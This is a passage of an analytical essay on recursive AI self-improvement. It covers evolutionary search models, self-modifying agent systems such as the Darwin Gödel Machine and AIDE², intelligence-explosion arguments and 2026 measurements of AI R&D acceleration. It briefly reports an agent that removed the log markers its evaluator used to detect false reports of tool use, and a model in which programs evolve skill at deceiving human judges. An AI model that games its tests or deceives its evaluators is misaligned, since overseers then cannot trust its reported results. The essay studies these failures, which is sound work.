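They then let the climate change, so that the share of wet years goes from 40 to 60 percent. Birds that keep the old habit have a regret of 0.081, which means that they grow about 8 percent less per generation than birds with the new one. At the start, one bird in ten thousand already has the new habit. Lo and Zhao compare three ways for the population to adapt:

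- Under selection alone, habits never change, and the adapted birds slowly outnumber the rest.
- Under inherited learning, the other birds also close a fixed share of the gap between their habit and the best one in each generation, and their offspring start from there. In the main example this share is 10 percent.
- Under agent-directed evolution, each generation first produces one or more variants of its habit. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to a maximum of half in the example. An evaluator picks the best variant, and learning then continues from it.

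| Mechanism | Long-run fall in regret per generation | Generations to remove 99 percent of the regret |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 15 percent | 145 |
| Inherited learning | 19 percent | 22 |
| Learning plus one variant | 56 percent | 6.2 |
| Learning plus ten variants | not reported | 3.9 |

Selection alone takes so long mainly because the adapted birds are rare at first. With an 8 percent advantage, they need about 114 generations to go from one in ten thousand to half the population. Learning removes this delay because the other birds can improve without being replaced.

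The ranking holds in the long run only if learning is effective enough. The share of the gap that learning closes in each generation has to be greater than

$$1 - e^{-\Delta},$$

where *Δ* is the regret of the old habit. In the example this is 7.8 percent, the same as the growth disadvantage of the unadapted birds. If learning closed only 5 percent of the gap, regret would eventually fall by about 10 percent a generation, more slowly than under selection alone. The reason is that birds that learn a little become hard to replace. Selection would have removed them if they had stayed as they were, but it hardly distinguishes between birds that are nearly right and birds that are exactly right.

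More variants always help, though by less and less. On the easiest problems, where a single variant might close the whole gap, *n* variants add

$$2\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n\right) \approx 2\ln n$$

to the long-run rate at which regret falls. Going from ten variants to ten thousand therefore makes the search only a little more than three times as fast. On harder problems, where no variant can close more than a share *ρ* of the gap, the added rate can never exceed −2 ln(1 − *ρ*). If *ρ* is one half, as in the table, even an unlimited number of variants would give less than twice the rate that one variant gives.

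Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations as an example of large-scale search. About 10,000 AI agents explored different approaches in parallel and reached the solution in about 88 hours. In the model, an agent optimizing only for speed would likewise produce as many variants as it could. If each variant uses resources and the agent is trying to limit the total, it should produce fewer variants on hard problems, because each one achieves less.

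The model assumes most of the value of having a goal, because every variant moves in the right direction and the evaluator always identifies the best one. These figures therefore don't measure how much better directed search is in reality. The population that relies on selection alone also has no mutation, so it could never adapt if nobody had the right habit at the start. The model does show that once someone has a goal, its benefit depends on how large an improvement a single good idea can make, and that more attempts can't make up for ideas that each improve things only a little.

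### Aiming at the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. Suppose it gives the highest scores to birds that nest on high ground 90 percent of the time, although 60 percent is best. As the birds' habit moves from 40 percent toward 60, their regret falls almost to zero. Selection then moves the habit past 60, and regret rises to 0.31, nearly four times its starting value, as the habit approaches 90 percent. The evaluator's scores improve in every generation, and producing more variants brings the birds to the wrong habit sooner.

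Natural selection can eventually correct the mistake, because it depends on how many chicks survive, not on the evaluator's scores. Birds with the right habit will come to outnumber the rest, provided some of them are left. The correction is slow when the target is nearly right. With a target of 70 percent, regret in the population would eventually fall by only about 4 percent a generation.

This result weakens the optimists' argument from evolution's lack of a goal. A goal makes a search faster at reaching whatever the evaluator rewards, so it helps only to the extent that the evaluator is right. In natural selection, the evaluator can't be wrong about reproduction, because the number of offspring is both what selection rewards and what it produces.

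### AIs that design their descendants

Lo and Zhao's variants always improve on their parents, but an AI that designs its own successor could make a worse one. Harris allows for this in his model of self-designing AIs. All possible programs form an endlessly branching tree, and each program has some probability of designing each of its possible successors. People decide a program's fitness, which is how much computing power its descendants receive, but they don't control which designs it proposes.

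Fitness need not rise in this model, even though people reward it. In the simplest case, the tree has only one branch, and each program designs a successor slightly worse than itself. People can then choose only between running a worse program and running nothing. Biological mutation carries less of this risk because most offspring closely resemble their parents, while a program may have almost nothing in common with the one that designed it.

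Even when good branches exist, the program that is fittest now may not start one. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After ten generations, A's lineage has doubled and B's has grown 38-fold. Harris proves that a lineage's long-run success depends on the geometric mean, across generations, of its members' average fitness, which nobody can calculate from the first program's score.

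He then looks for conditions that would make fitness rise. One mild condition is that every program has a probability of at least *η* of designing a successor as fit as itself. The long-run geometric mean is then at least *η* times the highest fitness any program in the tree can reach. But if *η* is 0.1, this guarantees only a tenth of the maximum, and average fitness can keep rising and falling.

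A stronger condition, which Harris calls *η*-locking, ensures success if fitness also has an upper limit. Under this condition, every program has at least a probability *η* of producing a locked copy of itself, which can make only further copies. Average fitness then converges to the highest reachable value, because once a very fit program has appeared, its locked copies multiply at the same high rate forever and outgrow everything less fit. Without an upper limit, this argument fails because new designs can keep overtaking the locked copies, and a large share of each new design's offspring may be failures.

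The theorem doesn't give a time by which fitness will approach the maximum, and the maximum depends on what the programs can design. Eventually nearly the whole population consists of locked copies, which never design anything new. Locking protects past progress, so people would still need good designers to make more.

Harris reaches a similar conclusion to Lo and Zhao about evaluators. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of its real ability and its skill at deceiving its human judges, and the two evolve independently. Under locking and bounded fitness, the population then reaches the highest levels of both ability and deception available to it. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with automatic tests, which would remove the reward for deceiving people, but he accepts that programs might find other ways to cheat. His model leaves out communication between AIs and the merging of their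 code, both of which real developers use.

### Searches over programs and agents

AI developers already run goal-directed versions of evolution on computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, as a loop that imitates natural selection. A language model supplies the variation by rewriting some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores go back into the population, and the ranking also preserves some diversity so that the search doesn't concentrate on one design too early.

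AlphaEvolve beat the best known solution to 23 of the 67 mathematical problems. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) notes that users have also applied it to tasks such as scheduling work in data centres and designing circuits. The method doesn't seem to depend on one company's models, since *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same kind that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

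People have to do part of the work. A user has to describe the problem, supply a first program and write the evaluator, and the evaluator can be hard to write. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering unstated constraints, and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

AlphaEvolve improves programs that do some other job. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system that instead applies the loop to the agent that writes the programs. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change on coding problems. They start with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent studies its own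 failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. Every version that still works goes into an archive, from which the system picks parents for new versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.

Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The language model stayed the same, so the gains came from the code around it. Zhang and colleagues also ran one version in which the original agent made all the changes and another in which each agent built only on the latest version. Both did worse than the full system. Because testing was expensive, each new agent had to pass a trial of ten tasks before it was tested on more.

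The archive works much like Harris's locked copies, since a bad change can't erase a good ancestor. It also lets a mediocre agent become the parent of a good one later. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by a measure of how well an agent's whole line of descendants does, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This measure is a practical estimate of the quantity that decides long-run success in Harris's model.

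*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from Weco AI that applies the idea to agents that do AI research. It has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a model, within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps the rewrite only if it scores better on data the research agent never sees. In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, of which seven passed. The research agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

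The highest of a hundred noisy scores usually overstates how good an agent is, so the results on other tests matter more. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any task used in the selection. But on two of the four, the version from step 47 did better than the final one, so the later rewrites brought no general improvement even though the grade kept rising. The search also kept some useless additions, including a new rule for choosing solutions that the researchers found had never affected a choice.

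Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether the improved agent was better at making improvements. They had the step-47 agent run the outer loop three times and the human-built agent run it three times. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the step-47 agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. They call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a search that follows a fixed procedure can keep producing better agents without getting better at producing them.

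### What people keep fixed

| Search | What varies | What people fix | Result | Size or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois maize | Genes, by chance | Oil test and share of ears kept | Oil from 4.7 to 22.4 percent | 100 years |
| AlphaEvolve | A program | Problem, first program, evaluator | New best solutions to 23 of 67 problems | Months of expert work in some projects |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Language model, tests, archive, choice of parents | 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench | 80 iterations |
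| AIDE² | The research agent's code | Language models, tasks, budgets, grading, rule for acceptance | Grade from 0.703 to 0.778 | 8 days, 99 proposals |

Newer systems allow some of these parts to change. In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), researchers train the language model that proposes the changes, using the results of earlier attempts. With the same search program and 12 hours on one graphics processor per task, the model's medal average on a set of machine-learning competitions was 39 percent before training and 61 percent after. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions other systems, such as Hyperagents, that can also rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves. Letting a system change its evaluator is harder, because the system could then raise its score without improving.

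Something like this has already happened with an evaluator that people wrote. Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents falsely reported using a tool, and the test relied on special markers in the agents' logs. Lo and Zhao write that one descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by removing the markers.

AIDE² gave a more encouraging result. Srikanth and colleagues tested its agents on writing fast code for graphics chips, a task that hadn't been used to select them, and checked whether the gains survived when the code became part of a larger program. The starting agent found speed-ups that didn't carry over in 55 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for the final agent. Hiding the data used to decide which rewrites to keep may have helped, since it favored agents whose solutions really worked. One accepted rewrite repaired a faulty scoring script, which was harmless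 but shows that the search could change part of its own evaluation.

In AIDE², testing a rewrite also takes far more resources than proposing it, as Shulman and Bostrom expected for simulated evolution. Better designers can reduce the number of tests by proposing fewer bad ideas, but they still need tests, and noisy results make it easy to keep a change that scored well only by luck.

These searches support the view that evolution was slow to produce any particular thing because it had no goal. They are weaker evidence of how much time a goal would have saved in producing intelligence. The AI systems also draw on human knowledge, and the comparison runs don't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of having a goal. There is also no test for general intelligence as easy and reliable as measuring the oil in a kernel. But many parts of AI research do have quick tests, such as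 how fast a program runs or how accurately a model predicts. Evolution's pace is a poor guide to how long engineers will need for that work, because evolution had no such goal.

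## Whether improvable intelligence would improve itself quickly

Hominid brains changed through natural selection, as some individuals left more children than others. Hominids did not redesign their own brains, and the more intelligent ones were no better at producing useful mutations. Human evolution therefore increased intelligence without recursive self-improvement.

People have since built on their gains in other ways. Farming freed some of them to study, science led to computers, and computers now help scientists. But as Yudkowsky points out, none of this let people enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the basic algorithms those neurons run. He infers that a machine able to do all three should improve much faster than human civilization has. It is reasonable to guess that the machine would improve faster, but the comparison gives no basis for estimating how much faster.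 The first few changes a machine made to itself could be easy and the rest nearly impossible.

Greater intelligence probably slowed our ancestors' evolution, if it affected the speed at all, because cleverer animals tend to take longer to grow up. A mutation with a 3 percent advantage needs 875 generations to spread through half a million animals. That would take about 290 years in a species with three generations a year, but about 22,000 years in humans.

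### Changes in how evolution works

The closest thing in biology to recursive self-improvement is a change that makes evolution itself work better, such as sexual reproduction. In a species that reproduces asexually, two useful mutations that arise in different individuals can't be combined. The two lines of descendants compete, and if one drives out the other, the lost mutation has to occur again among the winners. With sex, a single descendant can inherit both. Ten mutations that don't depend on one another could then spread at the same time, whereas without sex they might have to spread one after another and take up to ten times as long.

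Sex didn't start a runaway process, though. It appeared long before the first nervous systems, and no series of ever better replacements followed. A runaway process would have required each improvement in how evolution works to make the next one easier to find. The repeated DNA letters in Barnett and colleagues' bacteria made one gene mutate 10,000 times as often, which helps the bacteria switch that gene but doesn't help them evolve another such mechanism.

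Chalmers mentions in a footnote that evolution might count as an "indirect example" of a self-improving system, since less intelligent creatures give rise to more intelligent ones through reproduction, variation and selection. He sets the example aside because he means "creating" a successor in a more direct sense. The most important difference is that each system in an intelligence explosion is better than its predecessor at making successors, while apes were no better at evolving than fish.

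### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each machine can build a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows by a factor of 1.1ⁿ after *n* generations. Chalmers suggests that superintelligence could mean a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. This sequence passes that multiple in the 49th generation.

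In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the first generation gains 10 percent and each later gain is half the one before, so intelligence levels off at about 21 percent above the start. Gains could also shrink more slowly. For instance, the second generation might gain a half of the original 10 percent, the third a third, and the tenth a tenth.

| Gain in each generation | Level after 10 generations | Level after 50 | Generations needed to reach 100 times the start |
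|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent every time | 2.6 | 117 | 49 |
| 10 percent divided by the generation number | 1.33 | 1.56 | about 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 percent, halving each time | 1.21 | 1.21 | never |

The middle sequence has no upper limit, but it grows too slowly to produce much within a human lifetime. An argument that intelligence can always be improved further is therefore not enough to support an intelligence explosion.

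These sequences also don't specify how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations would take 49 years at one a year, but about four years at one a month. Chalmers describes an extreme case in which each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer and also twice as fast. If the first generation takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and infinitely many generations fit into four years. Chalmers says physical limits would stop this at some point, but he sees little reason to think that human thinking is near those limits.

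The thesis is hard to test because intelligence has no natural unit. If a series of machines scores 100, 110 and 121 on some scale, each gain is 10 percent. On a scale that uses the base-10 logarithms of those scores, the same machines score 2, 2.041 and 2.083, and the percentage gains are small and slowly shrink. The thesis holds on the first scale but fails on the second. Chalmers responds by allowing only scales that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence, so the choice of scale depends heavily on intuition.

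He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He responds to it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He thinks the difference in their design abilities was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. The example illustrates how a small advantage can have a large effect, but it is weaker evidence about a long series of improvements, because the computer can be invented only once and the next equally large advance may need a much greater advantage.

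### Yudkowsky's multiplier

Yudkowsky describes the same feedback with a number from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, a single neutron leads to a chain with a total of

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

neutrons, counting itself. That is 2 neutrons if *k* is 0.5 and 10 if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is above 1, the number grows without limit. Applied to AI, *k* is the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible. In the sequence that levels off, each gain is slightly more than half as large as the one before. In the sequence that reaches 117, each gain is 1.1 times as large.

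A *k* above 1 doesn't guarantee fast growth. The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was slow because the reaction depended on the roughly 0.6 percent of neutrons that came out late, from the decay of short-lived fragments. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same *k*, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Self-improving AI could also have both short and long delays. Developers can put a better program to use within days, but a better chip may have to wait years for a factory.

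Yudkowsky describes three possible futures. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1 because results grow only with the logarithm of the effort. If a thousand units of work improve a system by 3 units, and the system then adds those 3 units to the work, the improvement rises only to about 3.001, and further rounds add almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth for everyone. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the delays are short, so one system can get far ahead by rewriting its software or acquiring more computers before it needs anything that is slow to build. He argues for the third future, partly from the hominid record. But that record contains no value of *k* for a mind that works on itself, so it can't show whether that value is above or below 1.

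### When growth speeds up

Economists who study research use a model that separates two things *k* runs together: how much extra research helps, and how much harder progress becomes. Let *A* be the capability of AI and *R* the research effort that goes into improving it. The growth rate of *A* is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta},$$

where *c* is a constant. If *λ* is 1, doubling the research doubles the speed of progress. It will be less than 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly the good ideas run out. If *β* is 1, then once capability has doubled, the same amount of research produces progress at half the rate.

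Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. We can measure *A* by how much research they get done, for example by how many equally good AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run, which avoids the problem of choosing a scale for intelligence. Then *R* is proportional to *A*, and

$$\text{growth rate} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Growth accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if *λ* is smaller. Each doubling takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are as follows:

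| *λ* − *β* | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 3.5 years | 20 years |

In the first row, *A* becomes infinite after about 7.7 years, by which time the model has stopped describing anything real. In the last row, capability still rises a thousandfold in twenty years even though growth keeps slowing. When *λ* is close to *β*, the initial speed of growth matters at least as much as which of the two is larger, although people often treat *λ* = *β* as the line between explosive growth and growth that fizzles out.

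It is possible to estimate the ratio of *λ* to *β* roughly from past progress. If growth has been steady, extra research must have just made up for the increasing difficulty, so *R*^*λ* rose by the same factor as *A*^*β*. Therefore

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\ln(\text{yearly growth factor of } A)}{\ln(\text{yearly growth factor of } R)}.$$

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, collects estimates of how quickly AI methods become more efficient. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three each year over the past decade, and by a factor of about six each year for recent models, according to a 2025 estimate.

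The ratio's denominator, the growth in research effort, is hard to estimate. If research effort means the number of researchers, and that grows by 50 percent a year, the ratio is 2.7 with the threefold figure, and growth should accelerate easily once AI does the work. But AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If research effort has grown that fast, the ratio is only 0.8 with the threefold figure and 1.3 with the sixfold one.

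The need for experiments also raises the ratio of *λ* to *β* required for growth to accelerate, because better AI provides more researchers but not more chips. Suppose that research effort is the geometric mean of the two, so that doubling only one of them raises it by 41 percent. With a fixed stock of chips, *R* then grows as the square root of *A*, and growth accelerates only if the ratio is more than 2. Under the same assumption, past research effort grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year (the square root of 1.5 × 4). The ratio is 1.2 if methods became three times as efficient each year, and exactly 2 if they became six times as efficient. The available figures are consistent with acceleration, steady growth or slowdown.

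### Thorstad's doubts

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow fast enough for an explosion. One is that claims of such fast growth are very unlikely to begin with, so they need very strong evidence rather than a few suggestive considerations. Believers in an explosion expect growth to stay exponential or faster until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Growth of 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to produce a thousandfold increase, whereas in a model by Bostrom intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite in 18.

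He also warns against assuming that a curve will stay steep because it has been steep so far. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for much of that time it grew exponentially or faster. A well-known model published in 1960 predicted that, if this continued, the population would be infinite by 2026. It is now a little over eight billion, and demographers expect it to level off. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect limits of some kind to turn the curve for AI into an S, but they say nobody knows at what point.

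Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the fish near the surface are caught first, leaving the deeper, warier ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Even sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance about every two years, took more and more research, the productivity of which fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

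The reply, which draws on work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is that diminishing returns can coexist with accelerating growth. In the model, ideas become harder to find whenever *β* is above zero, but growth slows only if *β* is larger than *λ*. Thorstad's example of chips illustrates this well. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies performance by about three million. Research effort rose 18-fold to keep that pace, so

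$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\ln(3{,}000{,}000)}{\ln 18} \approx 5.2.$$

If research effort had risen in proportion to chip performance, it would have grown three-million-fold instead of 18-fold, and progress would have accelerated enormously. Research effort didn't grow that much because chips don't design their successors. We therefore can't conclude from declining productivity in a field that depends on human researchers that AI research would slow down once AI systems did it.

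Returns to research seem to diminish faster in other fields. Rich countries spent over 60 percent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but crop yields grew 15 percent more slowly. If yields rose by half in that time and *λ* was 1, *β* was about 1.6, and research would have slowed down if its workforce had grown in proportion to yields. The reply defeats the general argument from diminishing returns, but it leaves open whether AI research is more like chip research or agricultural research.

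Bottlenecks are Thorstad's third reason. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

Even if 90 percent of the work took no time, research would go only ten times as fast. Yudkowsky's paper contains a partial answer to this objection. A system trying to improve itself would look for ways around whatever was slowing it down, unlike the uranium in Fermi's pile, which didn't push the control rod back out. The system could design experiments that need fewer chips, for example. Some delays would be harder to avoid, such as the time it takes to build a factory.

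Physical limits are the fourth constraint. Many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, if it hasn't already. Its end would remove one source of growth, though software could keep improving on the same chips. Fundamental limits on energy and computation cap how far growth can go, but they don't slow it much until AI gets near them.

Finally, Thorstad argues that adding resources increases intelligence less than people suppose. Fifty years of Moore's law multiplied computing power by about 33 million, and he asks in what sense AI became 33 million times as intelligent. The objection works against anyone who treats computing power as a measure of intelligence. It has less force against the growth model if *A* counts how many AI researchers the chips can run, since *A* can then double without any researcher becoming more intelligent. But many mediocre researchers may not find what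 one very good researcher would, and in that case *λ* is low.

Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people, or the machines themselves, may choose not to build more intelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive has called for developers to slow down together. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that its figures would probably change if they did.

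### What AI developers measured in 2026

AI systems now do part of the research that improves them, so their developers, but mostly not outsiders, can observe the feedback that human evolution lacked. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that public tests can show what AI systems can do, but not how much they speed up AI development. Measuring that speedup requires data from inside the companies.

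In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude does. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 broader and narrower types. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model graded the result on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it with full autonomy.

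This measures who does the work, not how fast AI improves. If the work Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, because people have to check its work and wait for experiments. The steep rise since February may also exaggerate the change. If many tasks were just below the level that counts as leading, a modest improvement in Claude would have moved them all past that level at once. Another limitation is that Claude did the grading.

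The last tasks that AI takes over may be the hardest to do without, such as deciding what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test that compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. If this skill keeps improving, less of the work will have to wait for people.

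Google DeepMind tried to assess the speed of the whole process, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It added that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* on November 29 that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the company's recent models and in how quickly it released them. Google had released four models between October 13 and November 18. Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that the process runs without people.

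The two statements may both be true. The October report compared Google's speed with its own past, while Kavukcuoglu was describing what contributed to the latest gains. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a large and growing share of the research while progress merely continues at its old pace. In the growth model, *R*^*λ* would be rising just fast enough to cancel the fall in *A*^(−*β*). Google's pace may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. But frequent releases aren't the same as faster progress, and a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a published assessment, so Google's October finding is still the better guide to whether its progress had accelerated.

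The most thorough outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks interviewing researchers and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI caused a majority of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) adds that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

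This result warrants caution, partly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions. The main estimate, 1.9 times the earlier rate, comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4 times. Progress can also speed up without feedback. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on a similar index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. People found those methods, and AI was doing little AI research at the time.

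Anthropic's view was close to METR's. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in the private version of that report and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

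To double the rate of progress, researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast, but estimates of how much faster differ widely. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that they would have to work about five times as fast. It interprets a model by the AI Futures Project as implying about eight times, and a statement by Anthropic as implying about 40. If progress depends on a power of researchers' speed, the exponent is ln 2/ln 5, or 0.43, on Redwood's guess and only 0.19 on the figure of 40. This exponent combines the effects of *λ* and the need for experiments, and it has to exceed *β* for growth to accelerate, so whether growth accelerates could depend on which estimate is right.

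Some readers of METR's report nevertheless expect an intelligence explosion soon. Ajeya Cotra, who proposed the evolution anchor in 2020, is now at METR but didn't work on the report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets the report as showing that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

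Such extrapolations are very sensitive to the size of the speed-up. Suppose that feedback caused the whole speed-up, that progress was at the old rate in October 2025, and that the growth model holds with *λ* above *β*. If progress over the following year averaged twice the old rate, the model gives infinite capability in January 2027. With METR's lower figure of 1.3, the model gives early 2028. With METR's upper figure of 3, capability should have become infinite in November 2026. The model also assumes that AI does all the research, but Claude led about a quarter of it at Anthropic in August.

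A second year of measurements would be better evidence than any of these calculations. If a new method or a one-time gain from automating code doubled the rate of progress, the rate should stay near twice its earlier level. If the gains are feeding back into research, the rate should keep rising as AI takes over more of the work, even after allowing for growth in staff and chips.
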